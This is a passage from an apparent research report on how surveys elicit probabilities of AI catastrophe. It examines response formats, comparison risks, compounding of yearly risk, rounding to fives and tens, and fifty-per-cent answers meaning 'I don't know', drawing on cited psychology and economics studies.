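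The stable ratio may be less impressive than it looks, though. Both new medians are close to one of the examples, the 1 in 10 million chance that a baby becomes president. According to Karger, the institute later removed the lowest examples and tried again, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. If many people did this for both questions, the two medians would be close together whatever they believed about AI. People would then be using "1 in 30 million" as vaguely as "2 per cent", to mean "about as unlikely as anything you've shown me". Karger wasn't sure whether these people were badly mistaken about the odds or were trying to say that the risk was very low.

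The affective reading doesn't easily explain the size of the fall. If the graduates' 2 per cent had measured their dread of AI, a few lines about coins and lightning would have had to cut that dread to a 600,000th of what it was, which is hard to believe. More likely, they felt about the same and wrote a different number. They could still have been reporting a mild worry, if respondents turn such a worry into whatever counts as a smallish number in the format they are using. But a mild belief would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the experiment which one they were reporting.

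The level of a stated probability is weak evidence of how people feel. An implausibly high answer of 2 per cent doesn't establish dread, because the same people give an implausibly low answer when the question is asked in another form.

### Was it the format or the examples?

The institute changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so its comparison can't show which mattered more. The respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have reconsidered their first answers. A cleaner design would mix the formats and examples. One group could read about lightning and presidents and answer in percentages, while another read about dice and car accidents and answered with "1 in X".

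Earlier experiments suggest that both changes contributed. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies of risk ladders, which are lists of familiar risks in order of size. People judged various hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The type of scale strongly affected the size of their estimates, whether or not they had seen a ladder or other comparison risks.

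The comparison risks had an effect too, making people who saw them less likely to grossly overestimate rare events. Estimates for more common hazards changed relatively little, so people's answers covered a wider range. Some answers are evidently closer together than people's beliefs are, and a few familiar risks can help to spread them out. However, the examples did not make people's numbers agree any better with their ratings on other types of scale.

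Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. That one comparison moved the estimate more than tenfold toward the correct answer, which is around 1 in 50,000. Rodriguez could reason this way because people know something about how bees kill, but a person comparing lightning with extinction by AI has much less knowledge to reason from.

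Another remedy is to enlarge the crowded end of the scale. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2000), in *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance*, proposed a 0 to 100 scale with a magnifying glass over the part between 0 and 1 per cent. Respondents can then mark a chance like 1 in 10,000 without using decimals. This makes room for small probabilities, but it doesn't help respondents who have no belief about the chance. The magnified marks may also act as hints. If the lowest one is 1 in 10,000, people who mean "practically never" may choose it for that reason, as some of Karger's respondents seem to have done with the lowest example.

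People struggle to judge small probabilities even when a researcher states them. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant, along with comparisons such as deaths in car accidents, to see whether they could tell how safe different plants were. They concluded that people need quite rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, particularly comparison scenarios placed on the probability scale. They explain this by evaluability, the idea behind Hsee's music dictionaries that a number means little without something to compare it with.

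*Dreadful possibilities, neglected probabilities* uses the affect account to explain a similar insensitivity, in which people may value getting rid of two frightening risks almost equally even though one is 20 times as likely as the other. Dread could also have played a part in the experiments by Kunreuther and colleagues, because a chemical accident is frightening. But dread alone wouldn't obviously explain why comparisons with other risks help, since a chemical accident is just as frightening after a comparison with car accidents. The benefit of context therefore supports evaluability, though not conclusively, because Kunreuther and colleagues themselves think the comparisons work by bringing out people's own feelings of risk.

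### Would experts move too?

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the lightning list on experts or superforecasters, but readers had already argued about what would happen if it did. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the institute's tournament report, one commenter pointed out that people see odds such as 1 in a million when they read about lotteries, and percentages when they read about elections. To that commenter, "0.1 per cent" felt like a low estimate of extinction risk and "1 in a thousand" felt like a high one, though the two are equal. Critics wondered whether the experts' median of a few per cent might have been something like 1 in 50,000 in another format.

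An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most of the experts had considered these risks before and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities. This seems right, but the effect could still be large. As a critic answered, the public's estimates fell so far that the experts' estimates could change much less and still change a thousandfold.

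Morris said the institute planned to test whether the best forecasters can reliably distinguish 0.001 per cent from 0.000001 per cent, which differ by a factor of 1,000. It also planned to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than, say, the risk of a lightning strike, instead of asking for a number straight away. By the time of the interview, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on events whose true frequency researchers know, and early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. But a method that improves answers about lightning may not improve answers about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the tournament's first results in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, and acknowledged limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented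 events.

If an expert's percentage would fall a thousandfold in another response format, we can learn little about what the expert believes from two equal percentages. If the percentage would hardly change, innumeracy is a poor explanation for the flat answers.

### Asking for disbelief instead

People may have graded beliefs about unlikely things that probabilities measure badly. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, tested an alternative from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which people rank how strongly they disbelieve something. Zero means it wouldn't surprise them, higher whole numbers mean more disbelief, and infinity means they think it impossible. The whole numbers have no upper limit, so there is always room for a less likely event, and the ranks don't have to add up to a fixed total.

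In the first experiment, 168 Canadian students ranked their disbelief that they would meet someone born and raised in Quebec who spoke only a given language. The median rank was 0 for French, 1 for English, 5 for Spanish and 10 for Urdu. The ranks were sensible but matched the students' probabilities only loosely, and small probabilities went with a wide range of ranks. So two people who both type "1 per cent" may disbelieve the event to very different degrees. Or they may just use the disbelief scale differently, since some students used only 0 to 10 while others went up to 100.

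In another experiment, students played hide-and-seek against a computer in a house with three rooms, then reported the probability that their opponent would use each room. They were told that the three numbers had to add up to 1. Go and Anderson excluded 67 of the 268 students because their probabilities either added up to exactly 3 at least once, as they would if a student typed 1 for every room, or added up to almost 0 most of the time. The researchers suspected that these students weren't engaged, and they may be right, but a student who doesn't know what a probability is would make the same mistakes.

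In the game where all three rooms were equally likely, 56 to 58 per cent of the remaining 201 students gave correct ranks, while 31 to 34 per cent gave correct probabilities. But this comparison favours ranks, because a student rushing through the questions could get them right by typing the same number three times. Across all the games, the students' probabilities correlated more strongly with the true chances (0.87) than their ranks did (0.77). Ranks may be easier to give, but it isn't clear that they are more accurate.

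The study's most relevant result for flat answers is that people often misjudge statements containing "or". Meeting someone who speaks only Spanish *or* only Urdu can't be more surprising than meeting someone who speaks only Spanish, because the first includes the second. But the median surprise rank for "Spanish or Urdu" was 8, between 5 for Spanish and 10 for Urdu. In a later experiment with 200 students, 37 per cent of the "or" ranks fell between the two options' ranks, and 16 per cent equalled the higher one. Only 31 per cent equalled the lower one, as Spohn's theory requires. Go and Anderson conclude that people average the options, although the students' ranks for temperatures in Boston in the first experiment came much closer to the theory.

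If people treat probabilities in the same way, averaging would flatten their answers about AI even if they felt no dread. A catastrophe "within a hundred years" happens either in the first ten years or in the ninety after that. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to the first period and, if humanity gets through it, another 10 per cent to the second. The chance for the whole century is then 19 per cent. A person who averages the two parts will say 10 per cent, the same answer as for the first decade alone.

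Averaging would also flatten answers about severity, but less. "At least a tenth of humanity dies" covers both partial disasters and extinction. If a respondent gives 10 per cent to a partial disaster and 2 per cent to extinction, the combined figure should be 12 per cent, six times the figure for extinction. Averaging the two gives 6 per cent, which is only three times as high. This assumes that people judge catastrophes as the students judged languages, which is a big extrapolation.

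### How a yearly risk builds up

The usual way to work out a long-term risk is to start from the chance of avoiding it. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent becomes 1.0 per cent over 10 years and 7.2 per cent over 75.

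| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 75 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 52.9% | 63.4% |

The total risk is close to the yearly risk times the number of years while the total stays small. Later it grows more slowly, because it can't go above 100 per cent. A tenfold longer period raises the first two risks almost tenfold, but the third only about 6.6-fold. Some narrowing of the ratio in respondents' answers is therefore correct.

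The risk from AI may vary from year to year. The chance of surviving a period is then the product of the chances of surviving each year, so the total risk still can't be lower over a longer period. But a constant risk is a useful benchmark. If the risk stayed constant, 10 per cent over the next ten years would mean 65 per cent over the next hundred. The respondent at the beginning of this report who said 12 per cent for the full hundred years was in effect giving the last ninety a combined risk of about 2 per cent, provided humanity survived the first ten. A few people may believe that the danger will pass that quickly, but others have probably never done the calculation.

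Research on seat belts suggests that people rarely work out how a small risk builds up over time unless prompted. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, noted that about one in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a death and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or some 40,000 trips, these small risks add up to about a 1 per cent chance of being killed and a 33 per cent chance of at least one disabling injury. When the researchers gave students the lifetime figures, 39 per cent expected to wear a seat belt more often, compared with about 10 per cent of those who got the figures for a single trip. Both sets of figures describe the same danger, so students who could convert one into the other should have reacted in much the same way.

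Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found something similar for floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*. People who read about the risk of flooding over 30 years perceived more danger than people who read about the risk for one year. A house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once in 30 years.

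People may underestimate risk that builds up over time partly because they ignore tiny chances. A driver who treats the risk of one trip as zero will also get zero for 40,000 trips. *High Stakes Decision Making* also lists focusing too much on short time horizons among the common mistakes in decisions about rare disasters, and someone who thinks only about the next few years will not count the risk that builds up after that.

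In the seat-belt and flood studies, researchers gave people the risk for a short period, and people failed to extend it to a longer one. AI survey questions specify the longer period, and hardly any respondents have a yearly risk in mind to extend. A respondent is more likely to have a loose impression, such as "it could happen, but probably won't", that isn't tied to a number of years. If they express that impression as 10 per cent for one horizon, they can easily give the same answer for the next. The seat-belt and flood results make this plausible, though neither study tested it.

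People sometimes give higher probabilities for longer periods. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a survey of 395 Americans, whose median estimates for human extinction were 1 per cent within 50 years, 5 per cent within 100 and 20 per cent within 500. If the risk were constant, 1 per cent within 50 years would imply only about 2 per cent within 100, so the estimates rose more steeply than constant risk would predict. Similarly, 5 per cent within 100 years would imply about 23 per cent within 500, close to the median answer of 20. These medians don't show that respondents calculated how risk builds up, and they can hide people who gave the same answer for every period. But respondents seem to have known that more time means more risk, which is enough to make the median rise.

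People who think about the subject for a long time can reason about it in much more depth. Karger described a project in which 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the topic. The sceptics put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.1 per cent, but gave a 30 per cent chance to a broader set of AI disasters within 1,000 years. At a constant risk, 0.1 per cent by 2100 would grow to only about 1.3 per cent over that period. The worried group gave 25 per cent for the first question and 40 per cent for the second, where a constant risk would have taken them above 95 per cent. The broader definition of disaster must account for some of both increases. The worried participants' answers rose little because they thought most of the danger would come early, not because they misjudged the arithmetic. Someone who saw only their numbers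 might have put the small rise down to innumeracy or fear.

### Where innumeracy runs out

Failure to add up risk over time can't explain why answers stay the same when severity changes, because the questions about a tenth of humanity and about everyone cover the same years. Trouble with small probabilities can flatten both kinds of answer, but mainly near the bottom of the scale, where respondents have to choose between 0.1 and 0.001.

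At higher probabilities, adjusting an answer for severity takes very little numeracy. A respondent who has said 20 per cent for the death of at least a tenth of humanity only needs to see that the death of everyone is a narrower outcome and pick a number below 20. That is about as hard as saying whether 1, 5 or 10 per cent is the biggest risk. Some people get even that wrong, and others may be using "20 per cent" as loosely as Khan seems to have used 15. But most people who say 20 both times could surely have given a smaller number if they had wanted to, unless the number they had in mind was so close to 20 that they rounded it to 20.

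## Rounding to fives and tens

If someone believes there is a 22 per cent chance that a tenth of humanity will die and an 18 per cent chance that everyone will, they may well round both to 20. Their answers are then flat, even though they understand percentages and have taken some care.

In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari describe rounding as reporting one value whenever the actual number lies within an interval. A person who rounds to the nearest five writes 20 for anything between 17.5 and 22.5. Rounding shows up in the data as heaping, where answers pile up at a few values, such as 5, 10 and 50, with very few in between.

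Nearly everyone rounds probabilities. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, used to ask for the chance of an economic depression in the United States within ten years. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) found in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* that only about 1 per cent of about 50,000 replies were numbers other than multiples of five.

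### Working out a person's grid

We can't tell from a single answer of 10 whether the person rounds to the nearest one, five or ten, so Manski and Molinari look at the person's other answers. Someone who answers 10, 30, 70 and 80 seems to be rounding to tens, while a 35 among those answers would suggest rounding to fives. The researcher then replaces each answer with the interval it implies, so 10 becomes 5 to 15 if the person rounds to tens and 7.5 to 12.5 if they round to fives.

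Giustinelli and colleagues refined this method by allowing for people who round differently near the ends of the scale (below 25 and above 75) than in the middle. In their example, a respondent answers 5, 30, 60 and 85. The original method would treat every answer as rounded to the nearest five, while the refined one assumes rounding to fives near the ends and to tens in the middle. The 5 therefore stands for 2.5 to 7.5, and the 30 for 25 to 35.

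They also want at least two answers as evidence before they assign anyone a finer grid, because assuming too fine a grid can produce an interval that excludes the person's belief. An interval based on too coarse a grid still contains the belief but is wider than it needs to be.

The same reasoning applies to the respondent at the beginning of this report, who said 10 per cent for ten years and perhaps 12 for a hundred. Someone who answers 12 can evidently use numbers that aren't multiples of five, so their 10 probably means something close to 10. Rounding therefore doesn't explain well why the two answers are so similar.

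### What an answer of 5 or 10 can mean

Giustinelli and colleagues applied their method to the survey's answers from 2002 to 2014, an average of 107 answers from each of about 28,000 people. About half the respondents rounded more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5 per cent did the reverse. People with more education or higher scores on cognitive tests tended to round less.

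People's rounding habits were somewhat stable between the 2002 and 2004 surveys. Of the respondents, 41 per cent stayed in exactly the same category of rounding, compared with about 30 per cent expected by chance. About 80 per cent stayed in the same category or moved to a neighbouring one, but about 70 per cent would have done so even if their habits in the two years had been unrelated, because most people fall into two neighbouring categories. In the version published in 2022, Giustinelli and colleagues also validated the method on answers from 2016.

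Many people round more finely near 0 and 100 per cent, so answers around 5 per cent are more informative than answers around 50. But rounding also varies by topic. On questions about the economy, which are probably the closest to questions about AI, about half of the respondents rounded to tens even near the ends of the scale, a quarter rounded to fives and 9 per cent rounded to ones.

| Answer | Belief if rounding to ones | Belief if rounding to fives | Belief if rounding to tens |
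|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–0.5% | 0–2.5% | 0–5% |
| 5% | 4.5–5.5% | 2.5–7.5% | (not used) |
| 10% | 9.5–10.5% | 7.5–12.5% | 5–15% |
| 20% | 19.5–20.5% | 17.5–22.5% | 15–25% |

Someone who answers 5 can't be rounding to tens, so their belief is probably within a few points of 5. An answer of 10 could come from any of the three groups. If a survey asks only two questions, researchers have almost no way to tell how a person is rounding, so they can't tell whether answers of 10 and 10 reflect beliefs of 10 and 10 or of 14 and 6.

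### Differences that rounding hides or invents

When people round to the nearest 5, beliefs of 3 and 7 per cent both become 5, although one is more than twice the other. Beliefs of 7 and 8 per cent, which are almost the same, become 5 and 10. Giustinelli and colleagues call the resulting errors "boundary mistakes" and show how they could mislead an economist. Suppose one person puts their chance of living past 75 at 40 per cent and another puts it at 60. If both round to the nearest 25, both answer 50. If the second person works much longer hours because of that belief, an economist who treats the answers as exact will look for another cause.

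Rounding can also hide incoherent beliefs. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) examines the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge an event to be less likely than a narrower version of it. The paper notes that people tend to answer in multiples of 5 or 10 per cent, which makes it more likely that they give both events the same estimate. If a respondent gives 10 per cent to the death of a tenth of humanity and 10 per cent to the death of everyone, we can't tell whether they thought the death of everyone was less likely, equally likely or, incoherently, more likely.

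Medians are especially vulnerable, because a median is one person's answer (or the average of two) and that answer is usually a round number. Here are five invented people who all round to the nearest five:

| Respondent | Belief: a tenth dies (%) | Answer (%) | Belief: everyone dies (%) | Answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
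| E | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean | 9 | 8 | 4.4 | 4 |

All five people think the worse outcome is at most half as likely. Their median belief falls from 7 to 3, but their median answer is 5 both times. Their mean answer falls from 8 to 4, close to the fall in their mean belief from 9 to 4.4, because some people round up and others round down. Rounding distorts means much less than medians, though means have other problems, such as sensitivity to random answers.

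Now suppose C had believed 8 per cent instead of 7 for the first question. C would have answered 10, and the median answer would have gone from 10 to 5, as if the group thought extinction half as likely as the milder disaster. Large samples don't remove this problem. If 51 people in 100 answer 5 or less and the rest answer 10 or more, the median is 5. If two people switch from 5 to 10, the median doubles. AI researchers' medians in such surveys are often exactly 5 or 10 per cent, so we can't infer much about how far their beliefs moved from a median that stays at 5 or jumps to 10.

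### Why people round

Some people round because they don't have an exact number in mind. They may think the chance is between 5 and 15 per cent and write 10 because it is in the middle. *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities* (2019), also by Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, asked older Americans for their chance of developing dementia and let them give a range. Nearly half had only an imprecise probability, and almost a third of those with a precise one had rounded it. If a respondent's beliefs about AI are this vague, the ranges for two outcomes may overlap so much that 10 is a reasonable answer to both.

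Others round because it is easier. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* found that people gave fewer round numbers when they answered by text than aloud. This suggests that rounding partly depends on how much time people have to answer. But the questions were about things people can look up while they type, such as the number of apps on their phone, unlike the chance of an AI catastrophe.

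People can also use round numbers to signal doubt. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, listeners usually take multiples of five as approximate, and speakers use round numbers to commit themselves less when they don't know the exact value. On this view, "10 per cent" means "roughly 10", while "11 per cent" would sound as though the speaker had worked it out.

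Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, asked people why they rounded. In the German central bank's household survey of July 2024, people divided 100 per cent among several ranges of future inflation. Of 2,972 households, 92 per cent used only multiples of five, and 71 per cent used only multiples of ten. Having to make the numbers add up to 100 presumably encouraged this. After being told that they seemed to have rounded, 2,174 people answered a question about their main reason for doing so.

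| Main reason for rounding | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The round numbers were their actual expectations | 41% |
| To simplify the answer | 24% |
| Uncertain about the answer | 14% |
| To save time | 7% |
| Other reasons, including unfamiliarity with probability or inflation | 14% |

Only one in seven said they rounded out of uncertainty, and judging by how widely they spread their probabilities, they were no more uncertain than the others. But households that rounded more tended to be more uncertain, and Dovern and Glas cite a laboratory experiment in which uncertainty caused people to round. They also admit that people may not know why they round, or may want to defend their answer afterwards, and "These are my actual expectations" is the most flattering reason on the list. The survey is therefore better evidence of why people think they round than of why they actually do.

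Experts also round their probabilities. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found that over half of American professional forecasters' probabilities of an economic decline in the current quarter were round numbers. Their forecasts of inflation and unemployment were only modestly rounded, and there was little sign that they rounded these more when less certain. Dovern and Glas mention other research in which professionals who rounded more were less uncertain. An expert who says "10 per cent" is therefore not necessarily unsure.

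None of the reasons for rounding offered to the German households mentioned worry, so the survey can't show whether some people round because they are afraid. But most people don't find inflation terrifying, and 92 per cent of households still used only multiples of five. A round number for the probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore no evidence that the person giving it feels dread.

### What rounding costs good forecasters

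Rounding would not make forecasts less accurate if people's finer distinctions were meaningless. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts of world events, made by 1,832 people in a tournament funded by the US government. About half of the forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were multiples of five. The researchers rounded the forecasts afterwards and checked whether they became less accurate.

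Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. When they divided the probability scale into seven equal parts and moved each forecast to the middle of its part, the average error rose by 1.9 per cent for forecasters as a whole. For superforecasters, the mean rise was 40.4 per cent, but the median rise across questions was 10.2 per cent.

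Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy most between 0 and 14 per cent, where most figures for AI catastrophe lie. Their error there rose by 85.8 per cent on average and 32.2 per cent at the median. These increases are large partly because superforecasters' errors were already small. If an event doesn't happen, moving a forecast from 1 to 7 per cent raises the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0049, which is 49 times as much but still small. For forecasters as a whole, rounding in this range slightly reduced the median error, so many of their fine distinctions between small probabilities may have added little accuracy.

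A grid of fives or tens is finer than a division into seven parts, but rounding to tens can still lose information. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10 per cent also made them significantly less accurate. The difference between 6 and 14 per cent is informative when it comes from these forecasters, and a survey that records both as 10 loses it.

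This may not hold for AI catastrophe. Forecasters in the tournament made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and could learn from the results. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about human extinction. A superforecaster who says 3 per cent for one AI outcome and 7 for another may be making a distinction as meaningful as those in the tournament, or may just be used to giving precise numbers.

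### Beliefs too far apart to round together

Rounding can make two answers equal only if both beliefs fall in the same interval. When people round to the nearest 5%, an answer of 5% covers beliefs from 2.5% to 7.5%, so one belief can be at most three times the other. That limit falls to about 1.7 times for an answer of 10% and about 1.3 times for an answer of 20%. When people round to the nearest 10%, the threefold limit applies to an answer of 10%.

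Answers of 0 have no such limit, since 0.001 and 2 per cent both round to 0. People unwilling to write 0 may write 5 when they believe the probability is 1 per cent. In the 2022 version of the dementia study, people who had rounded or approximated gave a second, more considered answer, and their first answers tended to overstate small probabilities. If people do the same when asked about AI, an answer of 5 could stand for any belief from just above 0 to 7.5 per cent, and rounding could hide a hundredfold difference.

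But even this rounding can't hide the difference between 1 and 20 per cent. Someone who rounds to the nearest five would answer 0 and 20, or 5 and 20 if they avoid 0. Rounding also can't hide the growth of a constant risk from 10 per cent over ten years to 65 per cent over a hundred. Someone who says 10 both times either doesn't believe that the risk grows like that or hasn't applied the belief when answering.

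Researchers can check for rounding by asking, as the dementia study did, whether a number is exact or approximate and then inviting a more exact number or a range. A respondent who changes "10 and 10" to "12 and 7" had different beliefs all along, but if they insist on 10 both times, rounding is not the reason their answers match.

Rounding could hide a difference as large as 1 against 20 per cent only if people rounded much more coarsely than to fives and tens. In each survey from 2002 to 2014, about 4 to 6 per cent of the Health and Retirement Study's respondents answered only 0, 50 or 100. Such a person might answer 0 to both questions. If they answer 50 to both, they may not be rounding, because some people write 50 when they have no probability in mind.

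## Fifty per cent as "I don't know"

Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe all answer 50 when a survey asks for the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity this century. Anna has thought about it and considers the outcome as likely as not. Ben thinks the chance is about 40 per cent, but he only ever answers 0, 50 or 100. Chloe has no idea, and writes 50 because people say "it's fifty-fifty" about things they can't predict. Only Chloe's 50 is a fifty-fifty answer, meaning "I don't know" rather than a probability of one half.

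The survey then asks for the chance that everyone dies. Anna should normally give a lower figure. Ben rounds everything from 25 to 75 to 50, so he may think 30 per cent and write 50 again, but he would write 0 if he thought 10 per cent. Chloe knows no more about this outcome than about the last one, so she writes 50 again, and she would do the same for any death toll and any period. Someone who really believed the chance was 50 per cent would find it much harder to give the same answer every time. If the yearly risk is constant, 50 per cent over ten years becomes 99.9 per cent over a hundred.

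Chloe may have answered 50 only because she found the question impossible to answer. A reader who takes the number literally will think she gives humanity even odds, and may well conclude that she is terrified.

### Too many fifties

By the late 1990s, researchers had noticed a "blip" of answers at 50 in several surveys that asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find out why. The blip appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves, and vanished when they could choose from a scale with the options written on it. Anyone who really believed the chance was one half could easily have found 50 on that scale, so many of the people who answered 50 can't have believed it. Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that an open question leads some people to write 50 for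 the phrase "fifty-fifty", to mean that they have no idea.

But a printed scale gives respondents no information about how likely breast cancer is. Chloe still has to tick something, and if she ticks 30 for both AI questions, her answers are just as flat and much harder to recognise as "I don't know".

Wändi Bruine de Bruin led much of the later research on these answers. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (2000), which she wrote with Fischhoff and colleagues, found in a large sample of adolescents and adults that children, less educated adults and less numerate people answered 50 more often. People answered 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer something than when asked about the risk to one individual. The population wording is hard to apply to extinction, because there is only one humanity. A survey could ask how many of 100 worlds like ours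 would suffer an AI catastrophe, but that may be harder to imagine than the original question.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also found more fifties for events that people felt less able to control. Few survey respondents can feel that they control what AI companies do, so questions about AI should attract many fifties. This is the only result in this line of research that gives the affective reading some support, since feeling helpless is close to feeling worried. But people can also lack control and answer "fifty-fifty" without worry, as they do about a coin toss.

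Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, proposed two procedures for correcting surveys that had already used open questions. Each estimates how many people would have answered 50 on a numeric scale and redistributes the remaining 50s. If 30 people in 100 wrote 50 and only 10 would have chosen it on a scale, the procedure spreads 20 answers over other values. They tested both procedures on their own earlier data and then applied them to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution, so they evidently didn't think that expertise rules the problem out. The correction may give a better picture of the group, but it can't show which 20 people had no idea, or what any of them would have said about a different outcome, so it is little help in deciding whether individuals give flat answers.

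### Asking people what they meant

Researchers can also ask respondents directly whether a 50 means "I don't know." For *Measuring risk perceptions* (2012), Bruine de Bruin and Carman had 1,020 respondents judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether each number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say "don't know" about a 50 than about other numbers. Respondents with little education or low numeracy used 50 more often, and their greater tendency to say they didn't know accounted for this.

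The researchers could check these explanations against people's health. Someone who is old, has several diseases and often sees specialists should put their chance of dying higher than a healthy young person does. The probabilities that people explained as "don't know" were less closely related to age, disease and visits to specialists than the ones they called good estimates. So people who said they didn't know were mostly telling the truth. There is no similar way to check a probability of extinction, but a survey on AI could still ask the follow-up question.

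The Health and Retirement Study, the survey of older Americans that supplied much of the evidence on rounding, did something similar in 2008. When people gave a 50 per cent chance that shares would rise over the next year, the interviewer asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were unsure. Economists who used the data then dropped those who were unsure.

Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found a weakness in asking only the people who say 50. The paper uses three rounds of an American survey from 1999 to 2001 that asked about a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund. People first gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later, and then the chance that it would be worth more than certain amounts. Someone who had said $600 to $1,100 would first be asked about $500. They have just said the investment won't fall below $600,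 so their answer should be close to 100 per cent. An answer of 50 contradicts the range they gave and probably doesn't mean anything.

Gouret used this kind of test and found that at least 65 per cent of the fifties carried no information. But fifties made up at most 70 per cent of the uninformative answers. Most of the rest were other multiples of five or ten, which a researcher would normally accept as rounded beliefs. The test is deliberately cautious and only works for questions in this format, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, it shows that an answer of 20 or 80 can be as uninformative as Chloe's 50, and a follow-up question put only to people who say 50 will miss those answers.

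### When the procedure is confusing

People in the studies so far didn't know the answer, but people may also choose 50 because they don't understand what the researcher wants them to do. In *Simple Belief Elicitation*, Schlag and Tremewan (2020) had people play a game in which they could take a safe payment or gamble on a larger one, which they would get only if their partner gambled too. Afterwards, the players judged how likely others were to gamble. The experimenters asked and paid for this judgment in two ways, each with a group of 84 people.

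One group guessed how many of 20 other players had gambled, and won €2 if the guess was exactly right. The other group gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that a randomly chosen player had gambled. The computer then drew a random number in the same range. If the number was lower than their answer, they won €2 provided the chosen player had gambled. If it was higher, they got a lottery ticket with that number as its percentage chance of winning €2. Answering honestly gives the best chance of winning under these rules, but most people would need to read them twice to see why. Someone might believe the probability is 60 per cent but say 80. If the computer then draws 70, they keep a bet they think has a 60 per cent chance of winning and miss a ticket with a 70 per cent chance.

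In the group with the complicated rules, 27 per cent answered exactly 50, while only 5 per cent of the other group guessed ten players out of 20. The complicated method also took longer, 162 seconds on average against 56. Under the complicated rules, 45 per cent of people who got every question wrong on a short reasoning test said 50, compared with 22 per cent of everyone else. Schlag and Tremewan think that confused people choose the middle value. The link with the reasoning test is only just significant, though, and the simple method also asked for a count of people instead of a probability. Bruine de Bruin's group had already found that questions about a population produce fewer fifties, so the simpler rules may not explain the whole difference.

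The two methods were about equally accurate on average, and the overall distributions of answers did not differ significantly, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the cluster of answers at 50. Such a cluster is also harder to interpret when people could plausibly reach 50 by mistake. In a second task, people saw one ball drawn from an urn and judged the colour of later draws from the same urn. Under the complicated method 33 per cent said 50, and under the simple one 21 per cent did. Some of them probably believed it, because people reach 50 if they ignore the first ball.

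AI surveys rarely pay people by such rules, but their questions can be confusing too. A single question may combine extinction, loss of human control and an assumption about regulation. If respondents lose track of the question and answer 50 per cent, they may well do so again when the next version changes only the number of years.

### Going back to exactly one half

People sometimes give up a definite view and return to 50 per cent. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, asked 379 people at the University of Siena to solve a puzzle with two possible answers. In one version, one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Participants received ten clues and, after each one, reported how likely it was that a given suspect was guilty. They knew in advance that each clue had a 45 per cent chance of naming the real thief, a 30 per cent chance of naming the innocent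 suspect and a 25 per cent chance of naming neither. A clue that names neither is equally likely whichever suspect is guilty, so it should not change the reported probability.

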